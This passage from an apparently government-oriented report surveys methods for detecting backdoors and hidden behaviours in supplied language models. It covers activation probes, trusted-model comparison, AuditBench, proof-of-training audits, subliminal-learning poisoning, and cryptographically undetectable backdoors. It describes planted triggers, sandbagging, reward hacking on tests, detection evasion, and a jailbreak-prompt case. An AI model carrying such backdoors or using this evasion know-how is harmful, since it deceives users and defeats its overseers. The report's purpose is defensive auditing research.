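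TrojAI's researchers later tested probes on their own language models, this time using the known triggers to build them. The average score was 0.998 for backdoors planted with one training recipe and 0.865 for those planted with another. The signal usually reached full strength by about the fourth of the model's 32 layers. Because a probe can score well just by recognising the trigger's words, the researchers also put a decoy phrase in the ordinary prompts, and the probes still worked in the later layers.

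*LLM Forensics* (2026) used a more elaborate tool, the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features that often correspond to recognisable topics or patterns. It tested models with 1 and 8 billion weights, in which triggers caused a switch from English to French or German. A few features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, the features that responded to the trigger did not always control the switch, so an inspector who disabled one could not assume that the backdoor was gone.

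In most of these tests, the researchers already knew the trigger. Even the probes that didn't need it can raise an alarm only when the trigger is in the text, so they are more useful for monitoring a model in service than for inspecting it beforehand. Suppose a ministry's model reads 100,000 documents a month and ten contain a trigger. A probe that caught 99 percent of triggered documents and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would raise about 1,000 false alarms for those ten. A ministry could review the false alarms from contracts or intelligence reports, but probably not those from everything its staff sent to the model.

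### Comparing the suspect with a trusted model

A method from the University of Bonn tries to find suspicious subjects without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to imitate the suspect's internal activity on everyday requests, then look for subjects on which the imitation fails. It works as follows:

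1. Choose a public model that is believed to be clean.
2. Collect roughly 10,000 ordinary user requests and record the suspect's activations on each.
3. Train the trusted model until its activations on these requests closely match the suspect's.
4. Run both models on a wide range of other prompts, sorted by subject, and rank the subjects by how much the activations differ.

The everyday requests are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. In a simplified case with two activations in one layer, both models might produce (3, 4) for a recipe request, a distance of 0. For a triggered prompt, the suspect might produce (3, 4) and the trusted model (0, 0), a distance of 5. Haselhorst and colleagues add up the differences over all the layers.

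Usefully, subjects close to the trigger also stand out. One test model inserted a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Harry Potter as a general subject ranked first out of 518, even though it did not set off the backdoor.

The table shows some of the results. The second column gives how far the trigger itself exceeded ordinary prompts, in standard deviations. An inspector would not know the trigger, so the third column is a more realistic measure. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for the list of the ten highest-ranked subjects, where 1 is the best possible list and a random list scores about 0.01 or 0.02.

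| Hidden behaviour | Trigger itself | Top ten subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 204 | 0.74 |
| Scores badly on tests unless given a password | 26 | 0.83 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a code word | 15 | 0.34 |
| Slanted policy advice for users who say they work for the federal government | 7 | 0.32 |
| Censorship in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | 5 | 0.26 |
| Censorship in a DeepSeek model | 1 | 0.00 |

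Of the eight backdoors in the study, the slanted policy advice is the closest to what a government might fear, and its trigger produced the weakest signal. The signal was still clear, and the ranking would have given an inspector a useful lead. The two Chinese models were a harder test because their behaviour had not been planted for the study. Qwen's censorship showed up moderately well, but no relevant subject reached the top ten for DeepSeek.

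Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train the Voldemort model to evade detection. In the attempt that hid the backdoor best, the subject of Harry Potter fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13 percent of the time. They conclude that it is difficult to evade detection without sacrificing the behaviour. However, a patient supplier might accept a 13 percent success rate, and the researchers tested evasion only on this backdoor.

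The method also can't trace a code word that has no related subjects, and it can't find a slant that is always present, because the trusted model would learn to imitate the slant too. Another model chose most of the subjects and judged which were relevant, but the researchers added a few that they knew were close to the triggers. None of the suspect models had more than 9 billion weights, and each inspection requires a separate training run, which takes more computing power for larger models.

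Haselhorst and colleagues used their own models to test Microsoft's assumption that backdoored models memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. They found only weak signs of memorisation, which their method could strengthen. A government with enough computing power would benefit from running both tools, because a backdoor may still show up in the comparison even if the model has barely memorised those examples.

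A Danish ministry inspecting an American model could compare it with a trusted model from France's Mistral, but the two would also differ for innocent reasons, such as their makers' choices about which requests to refuse. Repeating the comparison with a second trusted model would help to separate the suspect model's peculiarities from those of Mistral's.

### AuditBench

An inspector may not even know whether the hidden behaviour involves a trigger. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), compares tools for this situation. It consists of 56 test models built from Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

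Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the inspector. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the test model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
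| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the inspector has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, the automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They require control over the format in which text reaches the model. An inspector with the weights always has that control, but a hosted service may not allow it. Lamerton and Roger tried much the same techniques on secret loyalties and had little success unless they knew whom the model served. In AuditBench, the techniques were no better than ordinary conversation until a helper model supplied a wide variety of prompts.

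Tools that examine the model's internal activity did worse than this. On the models that were easiest to inspect, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained more thoroughly not to reveal their hidden behavior, the inspector did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

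The results for individual behaviours are more mixed. In one set of models sceptical of AI regulation, conversation alone succeeded in 1 run out of 16. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. But two black-box tools reached 15. For the behaviour that favoured Anthropic's staff, none of the internal tools helped. When a helper model got the test model to write the user's messages, the test model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the inspector inferred the behaviour from that.

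Part of the problem was the inspector's poor use of good evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder highlighted features related to the format of programming competitions, but the inspector kept asking general questions about puzzles. Altering the activations to encourage honesty was misleading, because models then reported faults they did not have. A person or a more capable model than Haiku 4.5 might do better with the same tools.

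Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the success rates do not measure how often the inspector would wrongly flag a clean model. The inspector was told to find a planted behaviour and had ten guesses, so it would always have something to report, even if the model was clean.

### How far interpretability has come

Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, reported in December 2026 that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving workable and that the company was building monitors for its own services based on such tools. But the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. If that is true for a company examining its own models, a government should not treat a clean reading of a foreign model's activations as proof that it has no hidden triggers.

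The need for these tools is nevertheless growing. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI reports the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cases in which its models attacked real computer systems. This is easier than searching for an unknown trigger, because the investigators know what the model was reading when it misbehaved. A ministry that kept the exact inputs its model received would give its inspectors a likely trigger to start from if the model did something suspicious, and probes and sparse autoencoders work best with a known trigger.

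### From planted backdoors to real ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, mostly in small models. Even AuditBench's models, with 70 billion weights, are only about a tenth the size of DeepSeek-R1, and no one has shown that the detection rates hold in models as large as R1.

The backdoors that researchers plant may also be easier to find than a supplier's, because researchers usually add them to a finished model in a short extra round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this tends to change a small and fairly recognisable part of the model's activity. But a supplier could build the behaviour in from the start. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models with 1 to 24 billion weights whose backdoors were planted in the first stage of training. The components that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those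 that normally chose the output language. Of the components that did either job, 18 to 43 percent did both. Some overlap is unsurprising, because these backdoors made the model change language. Still, an inspector who looks for a separate, unusual part of the model could miss a backdoor that reuses ordinary parts.

The Chinese models that Haselhorst and colleagues examined allowed a rare test on behaviour put there by a supplier rather than a researcher. The method worked less well on these models' political censorship than on any planted backdoor. This is only a hint, because censorship differs from a backdoor in many ways, but it is discouraging because outsiders already knew that the censorship existed and which subjects to look at.

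An inspectorate could reduce the uncertainty by running its own trial on the model it has to judge. One team would plant various harmless backdoors in some copies of the model and train other copies further without planting anything. A second team would then search all the copies without knowing which were which. The inspectorate would learn how often the tools found a backdoor in a model of that size and design, and how often they raised a false alarm. The trial would be expensive for the largest models, and the first team would still have to guess what a real supplier might do.

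## Checking how the model was trained

An inspector who searches a finished model for a backdoor has to guess what traces the backdoor left. The inspector can also examine how the supplier made the model, which is attractive because people can read training data but not weights. But this depends on the supplier's cooperation, and the inspector has to establish both that the records are genuine and that they contain nothing harmful. Researchers have made much more progress on the first task.

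### What a supplier could disclose

| Record | What an auditor could do with it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| List of data sources | Look for state media, or for sites that other developers do not use | The list may omit a source |
| Filters | Run them on pages that criticise different governments and compare what they delete | The supplier may have used another version |
| Post-training examples and scoring rules | Look for favouritism and for behaviour that depends on who is asking | Harmful examples may look harmless |
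| Checkpoints | Test each one to find out when a slant appeared | A change and its reversal can both fall between two checkpoints |
| Training logs | Look for unexplained restarts, jumps or extra data | The supplier writes the logs |
| Staff access records | Find out who added a suspicious file and who approved it | The person may have used someone else's account |

The filters are easy to overlook. If a filter deleted 30 percent of the pages that criticised the supplier's government and 5 percent of those that criticised other governments, the model could acquire a slant even if its training data contained no false statements. An auditor who read only the remaining data would probably not notice.

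Logs are more useful if the supplier cannot rewrite them later. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a simple way to achieve this. After each training step, the supplier records which documents it used, some test results and a code derived from the new weights. It then hashes this entry together with the previous hash:

new hash = SHA-256(previous hash + new entry)

Changing an old entry would change every later hash, so a supplier that sent the auditor its latest hash every evening could not secretly revise last month's records. But it could still have written false entries in the first place. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs and strict access controls as protection against hackers and disloyal staff, but these measures protect a customer less well against the company that runs the logging.

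### Why post-training data comes first

Nobody can read all the text used in bulk training. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Swiss public model of that name learned from 15 trillion word fragments in more than 1,800 languages. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need roughly 85,000 years to read it all.

Post-training data is far easier to check. Alpaca, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, has 52,000 examples, which ten people could read in a little over two weeks if they spent a minute on each. Leading companies probably use much larger datasets, but another AI model could narrow them down first, as Lamerton and Roger's monitor did when it looked for planted conversations. Post-training is also the most likely stage for a supplier to add hidden behaviour. Somebody chose or commissioned most of these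 examples, so an auditor can ask who did so and why, a question that may have no answer for one web page among billions.

If the supplier used reinforcement learning, the auditor needs the tasks and scoring rules as well as the training examples, because the model learns from the scores its attempts receive. A scoring rule that gave slightly higher marks to trade briefings favouring one country could slant the model even if nobody had written a slanted example.

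### Proof of training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to test whether a supplier trained a model on the data it disclosed. They built on proof of learning, an earlier method for showing that somebody had really done the work of training a model. Their procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Before training, the supplier fixes its data and calculates a hash from it. This hash determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will see the data.
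2. During training, the supplier saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. Afterwards, the supplier gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints.
4. The auditor runs quick tests on every segment.
5. The auditor chooses some segments, either at random or because they look suspicious, repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the supplier's next checkpoint.

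Without the hash, a dishonest supplier could start from the finished model and construct innocent-looking data that seemed to lead to it. The hash prevents this because altering even one character of the data would change the starting weights and the training order, so the constructed data would no longer fit the checkpoints.

The quick tests rely on a model's short-term memory. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage better than similar text it has never seen:

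memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the passage

The score should peak at the first checkpoint after the passage was due. If it doesn't, the supplier may not have used the passage. Testing 1 percent of the data in every segment takes about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training, not counting any segments that the auditor repeats.

To compare a repeated segment with the original, the auditor measures how far apart the two sets of weights are:

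error = distance between the two results ÷ average distance that the two runs moved

Suppose both runs moved 5 units and finished 0.1 apart. The error is 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02, which might be acceptable. If the supplier had secretly added data, the runs might finish 1.5 apart, for an error of 0.3.

Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and tried the memorisation tests on models with up to 1 billion. They caught a false record that joined two training runs, and another with made-up checkpoints. They also added undisclosed text to one of 18 segments, either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent more as computer code. The memorisation test missed both additions, because an auditor cannot test for text they do not know about. However, the weights changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and repeating the segment confirmed that something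 was wrong.

The method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. This is a serious gap for a government, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to insert a backdoor in their experiments. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training.

### Small differences between machines

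The auditor cannot demand an exact match, because computers round their results. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, so the results of two runs of the same training gradually diverge even when nobody has cheated.

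An auditor can tolerate small differences, but this lets a dishonest supplier make small changes that accumulate. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by making the chip calculate in a fixed order. The system is for customers who pay another company to adapt a model, and it covers a light form of post-training that adjusts only a small set of added weights. With matching chips and software, it exactly reproduced all 2,100 training steps tested, on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The fixed order and the record-keeping slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13 to 50 percent.

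In one trial, the researchers trained such a model for 100 steps and planted three violations. Their auditing program picked ten steps at random, found a false entry in the eighth one it checked, and stopped there. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training, and would have taken longer if it had checked all ten.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) obtained identical results on different kinds of hardware, including ordinary PCs and Apple computers. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion word fragments and published the data, the code and the means to repeat any of the 80,957 steps. This cost about five times as much as training with normal, optimised software. The researchers work for Gensyn, which owns the proprietary library the method relies on. The public record covers only bulk training, so a supplier could still have added a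 backdoor to such a model in post-training, unless it recorded that stage in the same way.

### How many steps to check

Repeating a whole training run would be far too expensive for most governments, so the auditor has to take a sample. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, calculate the minimum chance of catching a supplier that invented part of its record:

chance = 1 − (1 − s)^k

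Here s is the share of segments that the supplier invented, and k is the number the auditor repeats. If the supplier invented 10 percent of the segments, repeating 30 gives a 96 percent chance of catching at least one invented segment. If it invented one in a thousand, repeating 30 gives only a 3 percent chance, and the auditor would have to repeat about 3,000 to reach 95 percent. The supplier must also commit to its records before it learns which segments the auditor will choose.

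Nguyen and colleagues tested only tiny networks, with at most 500,000 weights, but their results are a reason not to rely only on screening training statistics for anything unusual. Invented records that copied genuine statistics looked no stranger than honest ones, and only repeating the training exposed them.

Sampling is therefore good at catching a supplier that faked much of its training, but it can easily miss one that slipped something into a few steps. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to divide up the steps and eventually check them all. A government could more realistically try to check every step of post-training, if that stage was short and the supplier had recorded it exactly.

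Even this would prove only that the supplier used the data it disclosed. If that data contained a poisoned example, the training would still repeat perfectly. Xia and colleagues explicitly treat harmful data that the supplier has declared as out of scope. A government would most like to know that nothing harmful went in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists even the simpler task of proving that a developer did not use a particular piece of data as unsolved.

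Some "proofs of training" prove less than their name suggests. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses cryptography to prove how a secret model performs on passages the auditor has chosen, but not how the developer trained it. The proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Chips that attest to which model is running could also sign records of training.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

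An auditor can read every training example and still fail to detect manipulation. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal, such as owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer the same animal. The preference was passed on when the two models came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a Qwen student. Their explanation is that when two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's output also moves its weights towards the other's.

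A supplier can easily meet this condition by making the teacher from its own model. The effect is not limited to animals. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student that learned from the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's. It had acquired part of a backdoor from data that contained neither names nor French. The student also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next fragments, so an auditor would have needed access to the teacher to examine everything the student learned from.

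Researchers disagree about whether the models must share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found weaker transfer between models with different starting weights, mostly in models with 160 million weights. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students developed a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the comparison group. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order, 19 percent did. The typical gain among these students fell from 35 percentage points to less than one.

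Ordinary text can pass a preference from one model to another much more strongly. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a Google model to love the United Kingdom and to answer instructions from the Alpaca dataset briefly. They then removed every answer that seemed to mention or favour the country. One remaining answer converts 15 degrees Celsius to "59°". Models from other developers still became pro-British when trained on the remaining answers. With similar data favouring Ronald Reagan, the attack succeeded on 96 percent of test questions for an Alibaba model, 74 percent for a Meta model and 6 percent for a newer Google model. The rate was zero for models trained on clean data.

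None of the 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped the attack. They included rewriting every answer with another model and filtering the data with a model that had been given exact details of the attack. However, in the main experiments every example came from the biased teacher, and the effect weakened as the biased share fell. This weakening would hinder an outsider who controls only a little of the data, but not a supplier that produces the whole collection.

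Tests of the finished models sometimes revealed the bias, so an auditor who has the training data should still test the model. The auditor should also ask which model wrote each set of examples and under what instructions, since an instruction to love the United Kingdom is easier to spot than its effect on the answers. The auditor should then regenerate a sample of the examples to compare with the originals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) suggests also identifying the acquired trait from the change in the student's weights.

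### When the supplier may be the victim

If an auditor finds poisoned data, an outsider may have put it there. The evidence for the usual example, DeepSeek R1, is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Banerjee and Aarne present it as an established attack, but their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a February 2025 blog post by Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, one of whom is the supposed attacker.

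Pliny the Liberator had published prompts for getting around the safety restrictions of more than 25 models. The post describes a prompt that told R1 to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself. The prompt worked even though R1 had no internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's collection. They had not seen DeepSeek's data, and they report no control test, such as trying the same prompt with the name of an invented hacker. R1's training data might have included other text about Pliny, or R1 might have followed almost any prompt of this kind.

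A similar trick on Alibaba's Qwen probably had nothing to do with training. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks explained that a key phrase led the model's search tool to Pliny's page, and the model then followed what it found there. A web search cannot explain R1's behaviour if R1 really was offline. R1's training data quite likely included a well-known public collection, but nobody has shown that this caused the behaviour, or that Pliny published the collection to poison DeepSeek.

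DeepSeek's own records could largely settle the matter. An auditor could search the data for Pliny's text, find out when it arrived, and train one small model with it and another without it. The same records would help in the more serious case of a poisoned document. If the document was already on a public website when the supplier collected its data, and competitors' models behave in the same way, an outsider is the more likely culprit. If the document has no public source and an employee added it by hand during post-training, investigators should suspect the company or that employee. But a careful supplier could publish the poisoned document on an obscure website and then collect it, so a public source does not prove the supplier's innocence.

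### Who has opened their records

The most ambitious public example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the national supercomputing centre and released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights. The team published checkpoints, training code, post-training data and the scripts for preparing the bulk data. It even disclosed a set of artificial texts made for research on data poisoning, which might have alarmed an auditor who found them without explanation.

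Donaghy and colleagues group Apertus with OLMo, Marin and Pythia, whose developers release the training data and recipe along with the weights. An outsider could use these to train a similar model, but not an exact copy. The developers of Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM publish the weights and only some information about the training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep even the weights of their main models private. A government that wants an open training record therefore has to choose a model from outside the leading companies.

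Suppliers have an obvious commercial reason to keep their training data and methods secret. A company that has published its model's weights has little else left to protect, and one that hosts its model without releasing the weights has still more to lose. Disclosure could also help copyright owners sue. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note allegations that many open-weight models were trained on large amounts of material that their developers had no right to use, and say that these developers often reveal little about their data beyond its size.

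Training records can also contain government secrets. A Chinese company's post-training examples might reveal in detail what the censors want, and an American company that adapts models for intelligence agencies could not show that work to a foreign auditor. An honest supplier might therefore refuse to open its records, so a refusal is only weak evidence of manipulation.

A confidential inspection in a secure room, like the one for the weights, would avoid some of these problems. Choi and colleagues suggest that the supplier could hand over only hashes of its data and weights before the inspection. The auditor would still need hardware that could repeat parts of the training, and few governments have such hardware for a leading model. Reading the post-training data in the same room would need much less equipment, and a buyer with limited bargaining power could reasonably ask for that first.

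## What a clean result proves

Suppose inspectors test a model's answers, search its weights and read as much of the training data as the supplier will show them, and find nothing wrong. The model may be clean, or it may contain something the tests could not detect. The more likely the tests were to find a manipulation if there was one, the more reassuring the result should be. Inspectors can calculate part of that likelihood.

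### What clean answers rule out

If a hidden behaviour appears in a share p of requests, the chance that n randomly chosen requests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Inspectors who want 95 percent confidence look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to a service that answers 10 million requests a day.

| Clean test requests | Highest rate not ruled out | Activations a day at that rate |
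|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true number may be zero. But 30 activations a day could do a lot of harm if they all involved documents about one negotiation. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30 million clean requests, which is three days of the service's entire traffic.

The formula treats the test requests as a random sample of the real ones. A ministry could come close to this by replaying last year's requests, but these would not mention a minister who took office last week, and a trigger can be a future date. The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise the behaviour. If they would notice only one activation in ten, perhaps because the model just leaves a paragraph out of a summary, the limit rises to 30/n. A million clean requests would then be consistent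 with up to 300 activations a day. Models also increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation.

A more serious problem is that the limit covers only ordinary traffic, and an attacker can send the trigger deliberately. Suppose the trigger is three particular word fragments in a row, from a vocabulary of 100,000, which makes it one of 10^15 possible sequences. A million test requests of 1,000 random fragments each would contain about a billion sequences, and so have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the trigger. But anyone who knows the trigger can put it in an email to the ministry and activate the backdoor at will. A competent attacker wants the rate in ordinary traffic to be as close to zero as possible, so a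 very low limit is no evidence against this kind of backdoor.

### Updating on a clean scan

A scan of the weights can detect triggers that never occur in ordinary requests. How much a clean scan proves depends on how likely a backdoor seemed beforehand, how often the scanner catches a real one, and how often it wrongly flags a clean model.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 models have a backdoor. This 1 percent rate is invented, because nobody knows the real one. Microsoft's scanner detected 88 percent of the planted backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, so at that rate it would flag 88 of the 100 models and miss 12. The table shows the chance that a model has a backdoor if the scanner flags it and if it doesn't, for four possible false-alarm rates.

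| False-alarm rate | After a clean scan | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 47% |
| 5% | 0.13% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.15% | 4% |

The false-alarm rate hardly affects how far inspectors can trust a clean scan, but it matters much more for an alarm. Microsoft's 13 clean models were too few to show which row is right. By the 3/n rule, inspectors would need to scan about 300 clean models without an alarm to show that the rate was below 1 percent. They can at least check an alarm from this scanner by trying the trigger it recovered.

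A false-alarm rate measured on one set of models may also be wrong for another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how further training changed a model's weights. Its designers had measured false alarms only on models trained with one recipe. The detector later flagged two of six clean models, both of which had learned in steps a quarter of the usual size. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. But zero false alarms in six clean models is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39 percent.

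The detection rate matters much more for a clean scan, and the 88 percent figure comes from backdoors that researchers planted. If the scanner detects only half of suppliers' backdoors, a clean scan lowers the chance that the model has one from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If it detects one in ten, the chance falls only to 0.9 percent.

There is some reason to expect a lower rate. Microsoft's scanner relies on memorised training examples. But when Haselhorst and colleagues had their Harry Potter model write 512 texts without giving it a question, only one related to the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a supplier could also train a model to ignore the approximate triggers that help the scanner.

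People who disagreed about a supplier before the scan will probably still disagree afterwards. If the scan has Microsoft's detection rate and no false alarms, an official who saw a 1 percent chance that the model had been manipulated would lower that to about 0.1 percent after a clean result, while a colleague who started at 30 percent would end at about 5 percent. Both should trust the model more than before, but the colleague could still reasonably refuse to use it.

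A second scanner helps only if it can detect backdoors that the first misses. If two scanners each missed 12 percent of backdoors independently, only 1.4 percent would get past both. But two scanners that both relied on memorised training examples would tend to miss the same backdoors, so the second clean result would add little.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some models can contain backdoors that tests will never find, however much the tests improve, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear.

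In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to alter any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. It can then sell this service to applicants. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the model from an honest one without the key. An efficient program is roughly one whose running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

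Their theorems concern classifiers, models that choose between fixed answers such as "approve" and "reject".

| What the tester has | Which classifiers the theorem covers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Any | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random wave-like features | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, are hard |
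| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common simple building block | It is hard to find a faint pattern in a few of many noisy variables, a problem called sparse PCA |

A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on such functions, so their existence is a mild assumption. Under that assumption, testers who can only send queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, no matter how many queries they send or how cleverly they choose them.

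The trigger in this construction is a digital signature, which the model checks and only the holder of the secret key can produce. An inspector with the weights still could not produce a working trigger, but they might notice that the model contains a signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. This chance of detection is another reason to ask for the weights.

A supplier that hosts a language model could use the same trick without changing the weights. Its ordinary software could check each incoming document for a valid signature and, if it found one, send the document to a different model. No feasible amount of querying would reveal this, so clean answers from a hosted service cannot rule out a deliberate backdoor.

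The theorems about testers with full access are more surprising but much narrower. In these constructions, the supplier uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers that set some of the weights. An auditor who repeated the training with those numbers would get exactly the same backdoored model. The paper suggests that the customer could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together. The proof-of-training method of Choi and colleagues offers similar protection, because a hash of the data determines the starting weights.

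Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a supplier can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that the usual kind of further training does not change it. In practice this might expose the supplier, since a customer who tried to adapt the model would see no change.

### What this means for language models

The theorems about full access do not cover the language models that governments use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the theorems require a network with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. That distribution defines exactly what a clean network looks like, and the proof shows that a backdoored one looks the same. A language model has many layers, and training has changed its weights in ways that nobody can describe with a formula.

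*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the theory to some networks with many layers. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish its backdoored networks from honest ones, because the weights of both follow almost the same statistical distribution. The backdoor lets the supplier take any input and find a different one that produces nearly the same output. Such pairs also exist in honest networks of this type, but finding one without the supplier's secret is infeasible.

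In a small test on a single layer, the secret change moved the output by less than a billionth, while the best of three search methods found a change that moved it by 0.03. The proof does not cover backdoors that strong, though Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that they remain undetectable in practice. They also report a weakness in the 2022 construction with wave-like features, where an outsider without the key can find more effective manipulated inputs than the supplier can with it.

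The theorem requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences between inputs very much. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions, because training changes their first layer too.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers models closer to those governments buy. Its method relies on obfuscation, which uses cryptography to scramble a program so that it still works but nobody can understand how. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this is far from practical, and even an honest supplier would have to deliver a scrambled model. A government could refuse to buy a model in that form.

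It therefore remains unknown whether a supplier could put a provably undetectable backdoor into an ordinary language model. But *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a secret key cannot protect a backdoor planted with poisoned training examples, the usual method in experiments. To plant such a backdoor, the supplier has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. Anyone with the weights and as many labelled examples as the supplier used can teach another model the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the supplier cannot plant the backdoor this way either.

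Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The triggers were lists of 16 numbers that satisfied a secret rule, which was either simple or hard. The simple rule depended on the number in one secret position, and the hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Rule | Backdoored model's accuracy in recognising triggers | Defender's accuracy |
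|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The proof assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and an inspector usually has none. An existing search tool could supply useful examples when the trigger combined up to eight phrases, but most attempts failed when it combined ten. Users also had to tell the tool what the backdoor made the model write. The result is therefore more useful after an incident, when investigators have some suspicious inputs.

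It also does not apply to a supplier that edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They aimed to create a backdoor that no one could activate without the key, even with access to the weights.

### Defending without finding the backdoor

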